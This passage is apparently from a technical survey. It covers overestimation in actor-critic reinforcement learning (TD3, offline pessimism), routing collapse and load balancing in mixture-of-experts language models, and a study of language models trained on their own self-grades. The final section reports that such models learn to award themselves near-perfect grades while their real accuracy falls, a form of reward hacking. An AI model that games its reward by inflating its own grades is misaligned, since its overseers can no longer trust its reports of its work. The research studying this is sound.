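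The update must not change θ. If it also adjusted *b*, each step would increase *b* by 0.1, even after the action had reached 3, because raising *b* by 1 always raises the estimate by 1. The estimate would rise forever without any improvement in the action. A programmer can easily make this mistake, because the quantity that the actor's step minimises, −Q_θ(*s*, π_φ(*s*)), contains both sets of parameters, and gradient descent software can differentiate with respect to both. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (Hwang and Hong, 2025) defines this quantity as a function of φ alone.

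The critic learns in a separate step that minimises the squared difference between its estimate and the target *r* + γ Q(*s*′, π(*s*′)). The target must stay fixed during this step, because the purpose is to move the estimate towards it. Otherwise training could reduce the difference by moving the target towards the estimate.

Holding the critic fixed during the actor's update prevents the actor from changing it, but the actor can still exploit the critic's existing errors. If the critic rates an action at 12 when it is really worth 1, the actor shifts towards that action as it would if the estimate were correct. The actor's choice then enters the critic's next target, and the overestimate spreads to earlier states.

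Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that this inflates the estimates even though no step computes a maximum. They compare two small updates of the actor. One follows the critic's slope, and the other follows the slope of the real value, which the algorithm does not know. Then

critic's estimate after the critic's step
≥ critic's estimate after the ideal step
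≥ real value after the ideal step
≥ real value after the critic's step.

The first line is at least as large as the second because following the critic's slope is the best way to raise the critic's estimate. The second is at least as large as the third if the critic's estimates are not already too low on average, which is an assumption. The third is at least as large as the fourth because the ideal step is the best way to raise the real value. Under that assumption, the critic overestimates the value of the actor it has just helped to train.

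An experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, supports this account. Fujimoto and colleagues varied how quickly the target network followed the critic. When the actor was fixed, the estimates settled at similar values at every speed. When the actor was learning from the critic, they diverged at the faster speeds. In this task, bootstrapping made the estimates diverge only when the actor was also being trained to choose actions with high estimates.

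### The lower of two critics

Fujimoto and colleagues first tried the existing remedies. A target in the style of Double DQN made little difference, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and delayed networks are nearly the same. Double Q-learning with two actors and two critics reduced the overestimation without eliminating it. Their own algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and one actor, and uses the lower of the two estimates:

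target = *r* + γ min(Q₁(*s*′, *a*′), Q₂(*s*′, *a*′)).

TD3 also updates the actor half as often as the critics, so that the critics' errors can shrink between actor updates. It adds a little noise to the action *a*′ so that a narrow false peak in a critic's estimates contributes less to the target.

The 2018 TD3 paper measured the bias by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average reward in 1,000 episodes. The estimates from DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 builds on, were clearly too high, and taking the minimum of two critics' estimates removed most of the excess. TD3 had the best or nearly the best score among the algorithms compared on all seven tasks, but some of the improvement came from better settings. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, TD3's settings alone raised DDPG's score from 3,306 to 8,577, and the full TD3 algorithm scored 9,637.

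A further comparison isolates the effect of taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates. All the versions below use TD3's settings, delay and noise, and the figures are scores from late in training, averaged over ten runs.

| Target | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| No minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
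| Double DQN style | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Double Q-learning style | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |

Taking the minimum greatly improved results on three of the tasks and slightly worsened them on HalfCheetah. Adding it to DDPG without the delay and the noise lowered the score on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470 but raised the score on Ant from 564 to 3,819.

TD3's critics are much less independent than the tables in double Q-learning. As Nagarajan and colleagues point out, both critics train on the same samples and the same target, and both score the same action from the same actor. They differ only in their random starting weights. If one critic overrates an action because of these weights, the other will probably give it a different score, and taking the minimum removes some of the error. But if the target is 9 for an action worth 5, both critics learn 9, so the minimum is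 also 9.

TD3 uses the lower of two critics' estimates, so how far it corrects an estimate depends on how much the critics' errors differ. By symmetry with the formula for the maximum, the lower of two independent errors, each uniform between −*e* and *e*, averages −*e*/3, which offsets some of the inflation from the actor's search. Taking the minimum changes nothing when the errors are identical. Critics can make the same error, as can panels of language-model judges with similar training.

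### Learning from a fixed record

An agent that acts in the world is partly protected against overrated actions, because it tends to try them and then lower its estimates when the results are worse than expected. Van Hasselt notes that this helped Q-learning in the grid test, where the agent usually took the action with the highest estimate.

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record, removes this protection. Suppose a hospital's records contain 500 cases of treatment A for one condition, with an average outcome of 10, and none of treatment B. A critic must estimate B's value from other conditions, and it estimates 14 when the correct value is 3. An agent that could try B would soon correct the estimate. An offline learner selects B and uses 14 in the target for every state that leads to this one, and the records contain no case that contradicts it. More training on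 the same records does not help. Using two critics may help a little if their estimates differ, but neither has any evidence about B.

Researchers therefore make offline learners pessimistic about actions with little data. *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of offline learning, describes two methods: subtracting an amount for uncertainty from each estimate, or replacing the estimate with a lower bound. Conservative Q-learning, one of the best-performing offline algorithms, takes the second approach by adding a penalty during training that holds the estimates down. The resulting values may be far from correct, but the policy has a performance guarantee. Thrun and Schwartz suggested a similar method in 1993, which was to add invented examples with low values to the network's training so that it would predict low values where it had little data.

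*B3C* (2025) describes a simpler precaution for teams of agents that learn from a fixed record. The method finds the highest total reward in the record and reduces any higher estimate of the next state's value to that figure before using it in a target. The designers chose the highest total over the average because the new policy is supposed to do better than the recorded behaviour. If the highest total is 100, an estimate of 300 becomes 100, so values cannot grow without limit. But if the critic estimates 90 for an action worth 20, the cap does not correct the error. *B3C* also constrains the policy to stay close to the recorded actions.

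All these methods also discourage good actions that are missing from the record. If treatment B were really worth 20, a pessimistic learner would still choose A. This caution is reasonable when trying B is impossible or dangerous, but unnecessary when the agent can easily test it.

### Can regularisation replace pessimism?

An agent that can test its actions may therefore need less pessimism. Another way to limit the critic's errors is regularisation, which constrains a network to keep it from overfitting its data. This can mean rescaling the signals inside the network (normalisation), penalising large weights, or occasionally resetting some layers to random values.

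*A Tutorial* argues that agents that collect their own data still need pessimistic value estimates, even though overrating an untried action encourages them to explore it. According to the tutorial, inflated values make the critic's parameters explode, and the network then loses its ability to learn. If this is the main danger, a method that stops the parameters from exploding might serve the same purpose as pessimism. The tutorial cites research in which normalisation and resets showed this potential.

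Later results are less encouraging. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) tested five kinds of regularisation on SAC, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, with actors much smaller than usual. Small actors make the critic's estimates worse, so regularisation had room to help, but over ten runs none of the methods improved performance much. The paper also notes that layer normalisation, which earlier research had found useful for value estimates, still leaves them too high. Normalisation can keep errors from growing without limit, but it doesn't stop the actor from favouring actions whose values are still overestimated.

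In *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a penalty reliably made TD3's critics simpler by the paper's own measure. Performance improved most clearly on HalfCheetah, with a moderate penalty. The critics also became simpler on Walker2d and Ant, but scores did not consistently improve. The main comparison used only two runs per setting, so small differences mean little. SAC and TD3 normally take the minimum of two critics, so adding a regulariser to them does not show whether the regulariser makes the minimum unnecessary.

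*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) trains an agent against an opponent that disturbs it, and penalises large disagreements between each side's two critics on the grounds that these make learning unstable. Its agents were more robust than those of an earlier method, but they also differed in risk sensitivity, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The penalty is a strange choice from the standpoint of double Q-learning, because taking the minimum of two critics' estimates can only correct an error on which they differ. According to the paper, the penalty leaves some diversity between the critics, but two critics that both rate a worthless action at 10 would incur no penalty.

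### What underestimation costs

Fujimoto and colleagues accepted that taking the minimum could make estimates too low. They considered this far better than making them too high, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so does not spread their values. But an agent that avoids an action gathers no evidence about it. Suppose the best action is worth 10, but after some bad luck the two critics rate it at 8 and 5, while both correctly rate a mediocre action at 6. The average would favour the best action, by 6.5 to 6, but the minimum favours the mediocre one, by 6 to 5. The agent therefore keeps choosing the mediocre action, and only random exploration can correct the 5.

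Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, call this problem "pessimistic underexploration". They use two actors that each propose a next action. In one version, the target is a weighted average of the critics' lower estimates for the two actions. In another, it mixes the lower estimate for one action with a single critic's less pessimistic estimate for the other. Adjusting one parameter shifts the bias from underestimation to overestimation. The best value differed between tasks, since some went better with slight overestimation and others with slight underestimation.

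The number of actions also affects the size of the error. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested a problem with a single state, in which every action earned a random reward with an average of zero. With 20 actions, Q-learning's highest estimate was too high and double Q-learning's was too low. With 80 actions, both were further from zero. Double Q-learning is proven to have no bias when all actions are equally good, but the proof covers only a single comparison between independent estimates, and here the two tables trained on each other's values for 10,000 steps. The agent also mostly chose actions that looked good, so an action with low early rewards got few chances to recover, which may explain part of the drift.

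Li and colleagues propose a compromise between Q-learning and double Q-learning. Their method uses one table to shortlist the *K* best actions, and the other to choose the highest-valued action from that list and estimate its value. If *K* is 1, this is double Q-learning, with its downward bias. If the list includes every action, the second table is used for both choosing and estimating, and the upward bias of Q-learning returns. Somewhere in between, the two biases cancel. On the Atari game Asterix, the method scored at least 53% higher than the alternatives they tested. They also cite earlier findings that underestimation can slow learning and do more harm than overestimation, and that double Q-learning can settle permanently on suboptimal values.

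Hwang and Hong reach a middle position with a single critic. They train another network to learn a deliberately low estimate of each state's value, and the target is a weighted average of this estimate and the critic's. If the critic's estimate is 12 and the low one is 4, a weight of a quarter on the low estimate gives a target of 10. This method improved on the standard versions of several algorithms, including SAC, but the right weight depends on how much the critic overestimates in a given task.

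The same is true of the length of the shortlist and the balance between two actors. A researcher cannot choose these settings from the critic's own estimates, because the settings are meant to correct those estimates. In a simulator, the researcher can run the agent under several settings and keep the one that earns the most reward. An offline learner cannot run this test, because its recorded data does not contain the rewards that a new policy would earn.

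## Mixture-of-experts models, where chosen experts improve and are chosen again

When a critic overrates an action, the action itself stays as good or bad as it was. In a mixture-of-experts model, the evaluator's choices change the components. These are "experts", neural networks that sit side by side in one layer of a larger network, and the evaluator is a router that sends each token to a few of them. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so a high score leads to more training, and more training leads to a higher score. (Holland's rules could also gain strength by matching often, but they did not get any better.)

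Developers of large language models use this design because it lets them make a model larger without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run it. DeepSeek (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token.

### From scores to a combined output

A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, **x**. For each expert *i*, the router stores a list of the same length, **r**ᵢ. The layer then works in four steps:

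1. The router multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives the expert's score, *z*ᵢ = **r**ᵢ · **x**.
2. It selects the *k* experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts their scores into gate weights that add up to 1, *g*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), where the sum covers only the selected experts.
4. Each selected expert processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the gates: **o** = Σ *g*ᵢ **E**ᵢ(**x**).

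If three experts have scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 and *k* is 2, the first two receive gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The third does not process this token.

### What the router learns from a token

Training measures the error of the model's prediction as a number called the loss, *L*. Backpropagation tells the layer how the loss would change if each number in its output rose slightly, and this list of slopes is **δ**. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the consequence for the router. Raising the score of a selected expert *j* increases its own gate weight at a rate of *g*ⱼ(1 − *g*ⱼ) and reduces every other weight *g*ᵢ at a rate of *g*ᵢ*g*ⱼ, because the weights must add up to 1. The combined output therefore changes by

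∂**o**/∂*z*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ**E**ⱼ − *g*ⱼ Σ *g*ᵢ**E**ᵢ = *g*ⱼ(**E**ⱼ − **o**),

and the loss changes by

∂*L*/∂*z*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ **δ** · (**E**ⱼ − **o**).

Gradient descent moves an expert's score against the gradient, so the score rises if shifting the combined output towards that expert's output would reduce the loss.

Suppose the outputs are single numbers and the ideal output is 10. Expert A outputs 8, expert B outputs 2, and each has a gate weight of 0.5, so the combined output *o* is 5. With a loss of ½(*o* − 10)², the slope δ is −5. The gradient for A's score is 0.5 × (−5) × (8 − 5) = −7.5, and for B's it is +7.5. Training therefore raises A's score and lowers B's, which is correct because A's output is closer to 10.

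A third expert, C, would have output exactly 10, but the router did not select it. C's gate weight is therefore zero whatever its score, so the gradient on its score is zero. C's parameters do not change either, because their gradient also contains the gate weight as a factor. C's output is never computed, so the router's update reflects only the comparison between A and B.

*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) describes a common variant in which the router computes weights over all experts before it selects any. An unselected expert's score then does receive a gradient, because it appears in the denominator of the others' weights. This gradient is −*p*ⱼ **δ** · **o**, where *p*ⱼ is the weight of the unselected expert *j*. It depends on the selected experts' outputs and not on what expert *j* would have produced.

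With *k* = 1, the rescaling in step 3 would always give the selected expert a weight of 1, so its output would equal the combined output and the router would learn nothing. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore omits the rescaling in this case.

### From a small lead to collapse

Suppose two experts, A and B, compete for the same kind of token, and the router sends every batch to the one with the lower error. A starts with an error of 10 and B with 10.5, only because their random starting weights differ. With training, A's error can fall no lower than 4 and B's no lower than 2. Each batch an expert trains on removes a tenth of the gap between its current error and its minimum.

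| Batches so far | A's error | B's error | B's error if it had received the batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 10.5 | 2.0 |

Three batches would have been enough to show that B learns better, but B never receives one. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (Su and Liu, 2026) calls the router's concentration on a small subset of experts "routing collapse" and the effect on the others "expert starvation". Chance alone can give an expert its first lead. *Robust Experts* (2025) explains that random weights and random batches give experts different scores before the first training step, and some never score high enough to receive a gradient. *Rethinking Gating Mechanism in Sparse MoE* (2025) describes the experts that keep being chosen as "rich-get-richer" experts.

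Collapse does not even require the favoured expert to improve. Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, studies two experts that never learn anything. Whenever the router selects one, that expert's score rises a little, while both scores constantly decay. If *y* is A's lead in score, then on average

d*y*/d*t* = *a* tanh(*y*/2*T*) − γ*y*.

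Here *a* is the strength of the reinforcement, γ is the rate of decay, and *T* is a "temperature": the higher it is, the more random the selection. The tanh term is the difference between the two experts' chances of selection. If *a* is below 2γ*T*, any lead dies out. Above this threshold, an even split is unstable and even the smallest lead grows.

With γ and *T* both set to 1, the threshold is 2. At *a* = 1.5, A's lead of 0.1 shrinks to zero. At *a* = 4, it grows to 3.83, and A receives 98% of the tokens. B could then recover only with a constant outside advantage of more than 1.07 per unit of time. An advantage of 0.5 would have been enough for B to overtake A at the start, but it now makes little difference.

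*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses routers that give every expert at least some weight on every token, which makes it easier for a suppressed expert to recover than selecting the top *k* does. With two experts, if the one with less weight has a steady advantage, its recovery time is inversely proportional to its starting weight, so an expert that has fallen to 0.1% needs about ten times as long as one at 1%. A small weight slows recovery both by shrinking the gradient on the expert's score and by reducing how much a rise in that score increases the weight. In the paper's simplest model with trainable experts, no weight shrinks to zero in the long run, but the concentration can last for a long time.

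### Is the favoured expert's credit inflated?

Whether A's credit is inflated depends on the alternative it is measured against. After 50 batches, removing A and sending its tokens to B would raise the error from 4.0 to 10.5. A's difference reward is therefore 6.5, which justifies the router's high score for A. But if A had been missing from the start, B would have reached an error of 2.0, so A's contribution relative to that alternative is −2.

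Unlike H59 in Eurisko, which assigned itself credit for discoveries it had contributed nothing to, A does useful work and improves with training. Its credit is inflated when its lead over an untrained rival is treated as evidence that it was the better choice. After training ends, only the current performance of A and B matters, and B really is worse by then. During training, the router's choices still determine which experts will be worth using, so the relevant comparison is between A and what B would be with the same training. The router has no data for that comparison.

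Collapse also wastes hardware, because every expert takes up memory on an expensive chip whether or not it receives tokens. Han and Zhong cite both this waste and the training of the experts as reasons for balancing.

### The balancing loss

The commonest remedy leaves the choice with the router but adds a penalty for unequal use. The model trains on

*L* = *L*_task + α*L*_balance, with *L*_balance = *N* Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ.

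*N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is expert *i*'s share of all assignments in the batch, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router gives expert *i*, taken from its distribution over all experts before selection. With two experts and an even split, the penalty is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If expert A has 90% of the assignments and an average probability of 80%, the penalty is 2 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 1.48.

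The share *f*ᵢ is a count, which gradient descent cannot differentiate, so the gradient passes only through the probabilities. For one token in a batch of *M*, the gradient on expert *j*'s score is

(α*N*/*M*) *p*ⱼ(*f*ⱼ − Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ).

This has the same form as the gradient from the main loss, with the expert's load in place of the effect of its output. Unlike the main gradient, it reaches experts the router did not select. It raises a neglected expert's score on every token, even those for which the expert would be useless. In the example where A outputs 8, B outputs 2 and the ideal is 10, the main loss raises A's score. If A is the busier expert, the balancing loss lowers it, and α determines which effect is stronger.

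A weak penalty may have no effect. In a small experiment by Kiselev, two experts had to fit a function with two different halves, and an outside bias favoured one of them. Small values of the penalty weight α left the router close to collapse. Above a certain value, the load evened out and the error fell, since the task needed both experts.

A strong penalty makes the router's scores distinguish less between experts. The balancing loss pushes every expert's router list **r**ᵢ along the direction of every token, so all the lists pick up what the tokens have in common and become more alike. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trained two models with 64 experts per layer that differed only in the balancing method, and measured the similarity of the router lists on a scale where 1 means the same direction. With the balancing loss, the average was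 between 0.57 and 0.63, depending on the layer. With a method that sends no balancing gradients to the router, it was between 0.13 and 0.32.

The penalty also enforces balance in every batch, which is stricter than balance over the whole training set. A batch of chemistry text would have to be spread equally across all experts, even if the chemistry experts receive no more than their fair share overall. Chen and colleagues correct this by replacing *f*ᵢ with a value based on a running average of the router's probabilities over many batches. Their method did better than the standard loss in pretraining and fine-tuning.

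*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) fitted 16 simple experts to data from a known mixture. Adding a penalty on unequal use of the experts could make training less likely to recover the mixture in the steps available, even when the true experts were all used equally.

### Balancing by counting

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced a method that balances load without a penalty. Each expert has a bias that starts at zero. The router adds this bias to the expert's score when selecting the top *k*, but computes the gate weights from the original scores. After each batch, the method subtracts a fixed amount, such as 0.001, from the bias of every expert with an above-average load and adds the same amount to the biases of the others. Backpropagation treats the biases as constants, so no gradient passes through them.

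Suppose the router selects one expert per token. On one token, expert A scores 0.60 and expert B scores 0.55. On another, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.40. If A is overloaded and B is underloaded, the gap between their scores closes by 0.002 per batch. The first token moves to B after about 25 batches, while the second would take about 200, and the load may be balanced long before then. The tokens with the closest scores for the two experts therefore move first.

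Han and Zhong show that the biases work like prices in the problem of assigning tokens to maximize the total score while giving every expert the same number. An overloaded expert's price rises until enough tokens go elsewhere. Unlike in the Hayek machine, where agents set prices by bidding and kept the proceeds, these prices come from a counter and nobody collects them.

This stops popular experts from becoming ever more popular. An expert that improves on every token attracts more of them only until its bias has fallen, while a neglected expert's bias rises until it receives some tokens. In the earlier example, B would get its three batches, and the router's scores could then reflect how well it learns. But the counter doesn't measure quality, so B would still receive only half of the tokens even if it became better than A at everything.

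### Taking the choice away from the router

Experts can also select tokens. In "expert choice" routing, each expert takes the same fixed number of tokens from the batch, choosing those that score highest for it, so all experts have equal loads. If ten experts each take 200 tokens from a batch of 1,000, a token gets two experts on average, but some may get five and others none.

In expert choice, whether an expert takes the tenth token depends on how the later tokens in the batch score. Language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so this dependence can leak information about the text to come during training and make the model look better than it is. The 2024 paper on loss-free balancing lists this leak as the main weakness of expert choice. When the finished model writes, the later tokens do not exist yet, so there is no complete batch to select from. Li (2026), in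 *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives this mismatch between training and generation as the reason expert choice did not replace top-*k* selection. BASE Layers, an earlier method that uses an auction to assign equal numbers of tokens to experts, has the same problem, and running an auction in every layer for every batch is also slow.

Hash routing assigns each token to experts using a fixed function of the token's identity number. It has no score to inflate, and nothing an expert does can change which tokens it receives. The drawback is that the function ignores context, so the word "bank" goes to the same experts in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

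Ahrac and colleagues tested a router between these extremes. It has no trainable parameters. Each expert has a running average of the tokens it has processed, and a new token goes to the experts whose averages it resembles most, while the counting rule balances the load. How well an expert performs on a token does not directly affect where similar tokens go later.

### How the methods compare

Ahrac and colleagues used each of four methods to train a model of about a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. Excess load is how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average.

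| Balancing method | Perplexity, web text (C4) | Perplexity, mixed text (the Pile) | Excess load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 20.54 | 11.82 | 53% |
| Counting, plus a balancing loss within each text | 20.44 | 11.77 | 10% |
| Counting alone | 20.40 | 11.76 | 8% |
| Running averages, no trained router | 21.01 | 12.09 | 4% |

Counting spread the load far more evenly than the balancing loss and gave slightly better predictions. Most surprisingly, a router that never learns from the loss came within 3% of the best perplexity, so much of what an ordinary router learns may be which kinds of token each expert has already received. The averages worked least well on rare tokens and on tokens that fell between the kinds two experts usually received.

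Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, found the opposite ranking of the two main methods. Models with 10.3 billion parameters averaged 66.3% on seven sets of test questions with a balancing loss and 64.3% with counting. Models with 746 million parameters averaged 54.0% with the loss and at most 50.8% with counting.

*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, from more than 2,000 training runs. Within reasonable ranges, the balancing settings mattered much less than the number and size of the experts. One exception was a bias step of 0.001 in layers with 512 or more experts, which could hurt performance. This may be because the step is large relative to the scores. If the scores are probabilities, they average only 0.002 with 512 experts, so one step is half the average. This reason does not explain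 the result of Teng and colleagues, whose layers had 32 or 64 experts. The safest conclusion is that counting balances the load better, but its effect on quality is small and depends on the rest of the training recipe.

### Experts that select themselves

The remedies so far reduce the influence of the experts or the router. Autonomy-of-Experts (Lv et al., 2025) instead gives the experts more influence by removing the router and letting each expert produce its own score. An expert first compresses the token into a short list of numbers, **xA**ᵢ, as part of its normal computation. The expert's score is the overall magnitude of these numbers (their norm, ‖**xA**ᵢ‖), and the layer selects the *k* experts with the highest scores.

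The argument for this design is that a router is tiny compared with the experts and has no direct information about what they can do. Ahrac and colleagues found some support for the design in three existing models with ordinary routers. A higher router score went with stronger activity inside the selected expert, because the same tokens had trained both. The expert's activity should therefore carry much of the same information as the router's score.

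The design seems risky for credit assignment because each expert's score now depends on its own parameters. The next step multiplies **xA**ᵢ by another set of parameters, **B**ᵢ, so doubling **A**ᵢ and halving **B**ᵢ would double an expert's score without changing its computation. However, gradient descent doesn't particularly favor this change. As with a router, it raises a selected expert's score when that expert's output is better than the combined output. The problem of unselected experts remains because only the top *k* are trained.

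Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, removed the top-*k* selection as well. Each expert has a learned threshold *b*ᵢ and computes

*G*ᵢ = max(0, ‖**xA**ᵢ‖ − *b*ᵢ).

Expert *i* processes the token if *G*ᵢ reaches a minimum that the designers set for all experts, and *G*ᵢ is then its weight. Experts no longer compete for a fixed number of places, so activating one does not exclude another.

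On models of about 93 million parameters, perplexity was 31.2 with a standard router, 30.0 with Autonomy-of-Experts and 28.7 without any routing. On the largest models, with about 0.8 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 24.6 to 20.0. The average score on nine sets of test questions improved much less, from 40.0% to 40.8%. The models used nearly the same amount of computation, but the largest routing-free model had 8% more parameters. The design has not yet been shown to work well at the scale of commercial models.

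These experts still need outside control. Extra computation usually improves a model's predictions, so nothing in the main loss would stop all the experts from processing every token. Liu and colleagues add a balancing loss with two parts, one that encourages equal use of the experts and one that encourages an equal number of experts per token. During training, a controller raises the weight of this loss by a fixed percentage whenever the share of active experts is above a target, and lowers it whenever the share is below. The controller limits the layer's total computation but leaves the selection of tokens to the experts.

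The thresholds also start close to zero, so every expert is active at first and learns something before the penalty makes it selective. This deals with the early lead more directly than balancing does.

### What large open-weight models use

DeepSeek-V4-Pro combines several of these methods. Each layer has one shared expert that processes every token and 384 others, from which the router selects six per token. The counting rule balances the load with a step of 0.001. A balancing loss with a weight of only 0.0001 prevents extreme imbalance within a single text. In the first three of these layers, a hash function chooses the experts.

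DeepSeek also had to deal with sudden jumps in the loss during training. The engineers traced these to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse in a "vicious cycle". Their remedy, Anticipatory Routing, selects the experts for each batch using the network's parameters from some steps earlier, much as DQN takes its targets from a delayed copy of its network. It adds about 20% to the training time while active, so the system switches it on only after a jump and later returns to normal training. DeepSeek reports that this kept training stable but does not have a full explanation of why it works. The engineers also capped extreme values directly, so the delay may not be the only reason training stayed stable.

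Other open-weight models also select the experts with the highest scores. According to Li's survey, Kimi K2 selects 8 of 384 experts for each token, Qwen3-235B 8 of 128, and GPT-OSS-120B 4 of 128. Qwen3 has no shared expert and balances the load over a large global batch, so expert use can be uneven within a single text.

### A balanced router can still be a poor judge

Suppose expert A is good at mathematics and expert B at poetry, and half of the tokens come from each subject. Each expert gets half of the tokens whether the router sends every token to the right expert, sends every token to the wrong one, or flips a coin. The balancing loss and the counting rule therefore cannot distinguish between these three cases.

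The third router would even become correct if training continued, because A would learn poetry and B mathematics. The coin-flipping router would leave both experts mediocre at both subjects. Xu and colleagues therefore treat balanced load, specialisation and the quality of individual routing decisions as separate properties. They also point out that the total load can be even while each token's probability is mostly on one expert, so an even load does not show that a token's other experts have been fairly tested.

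When the load is uneven, the rarely chosen experts can still be useful. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) removed the least-used experts from two finished models. Performance fell by more than 10% even when they kept the most-used 75%. An expert that handles one token in a thousand receives only a thousandth of the possible updates, but it may be the only one that has learned to handle that token.

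Teng and colleagues tried to make the lower-ranked experts more competent rather than send them more tokens. Their method estimates each expert's share of the loss and gives more weight in training to experts with high losses. An expert's share of a token's loss depends on its gate weight and the size of its output. The method treats this share as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise an expert could lower the loss attributed to it simply by producing smaller outputs.

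The average score on the seven sets of questions rose from 66.3% to 67.7% in the larger model, with the ordinary balancing loss still in place. The average loss per expert hardly changed, but the worst experts improved. The researchers also tested sending tokens to experts in the middle of the router's ranking. This hurt performance 4.3% less than in a model with standard training, which suggests that the gap between these experts and the router's top choices had narrowed a little, though most of it remained.

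## Language models rewarded with the grades they give themselves

An expert in Autonomy-of-Experts computes its own score, but gradient descent still raises or lowers that score according to how much the expert's output helps. A language model's reward can lose this connection to the quality of its work if a developer asks the model to grade its own answer and uses the grade as the reward. The model can then earn the maximum reward by writing a perfect grade after any answer, without having to falsify a record as Eurisko's H59 did to gain credit.

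Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when language models are rewarded with the grades they give themselves. "Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of a reward instead of doing the task. The word comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats compulsively stimulated electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains instead of seeking food.

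### Why a perfect grade beats honest work

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that one action is always available and always yields a measured reward of 1. Honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1. With a discount of γ, repeating the first action forever is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and no policy can earn more. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best earns at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference between the two is at least

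1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*.

For example, if *r* is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, constant manipulation is worth 10, and one honest step followed by manipulation is worth at most 9.8. The loss of 0.2 is the same for every discount factor, so giving future rewards more weight gives the agent no more reason to be honest. Manipulation loses its advantage only if honest work also earns a perfect score.

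This lemma describes the best policy, which training may not find. It also doesn't determine how good the model's answers are. A self-grading model produces both an answer and a grade, but only the grade affects its reward, so an excellent answer and a nonsensical one get the same reward if the model gives both a 1.

### Three ways to use a self-grade

Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, under three conditions:

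- Control: the model answers, and an external check determines the reward.
- Honest: the model answers and then grades itself, but the external check still determines the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model answers and grades itself, and the grade is the reward.

The three tasks were deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The first two have a correct answer. For summaries, the external check was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

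The training method was REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method. Like GRPO, it gives every token of the answer and the grade the same credit, but it compares the reward with an average of recent rewards instead of the rewards for a group of answers. If the recent average is 0.7 and the model gives a poor summary a 0.9, the update reinforces the poor summary along with the high grade. Once the model always gives itself a 1, the average is also 1, and the updates stop.

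On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition soon reached about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. With external rewards, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, where high grades earned no reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts and two steps, and differed only in whether the grade became the reward, so the additional inflation of 0.37 must come from that change. The change rewards high grades, but it also stops rewarding good summaries. If accuracy in the Honest condition was about 0.20, as in the Control condition, the average self-grade there was about 0.75. Higher grades would then account for a little over half of the additional inflation, and worse summaries for the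 rest.

Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 gap in the Honest condition to overconfidence, but some of it may come from comparing two different scales. A good one-sentence summary can share few words with a longer reference, so it might deserve 0.75 from a reader and still get 0.20 from ROUGE.

### Does ambiguity make inflation worse?

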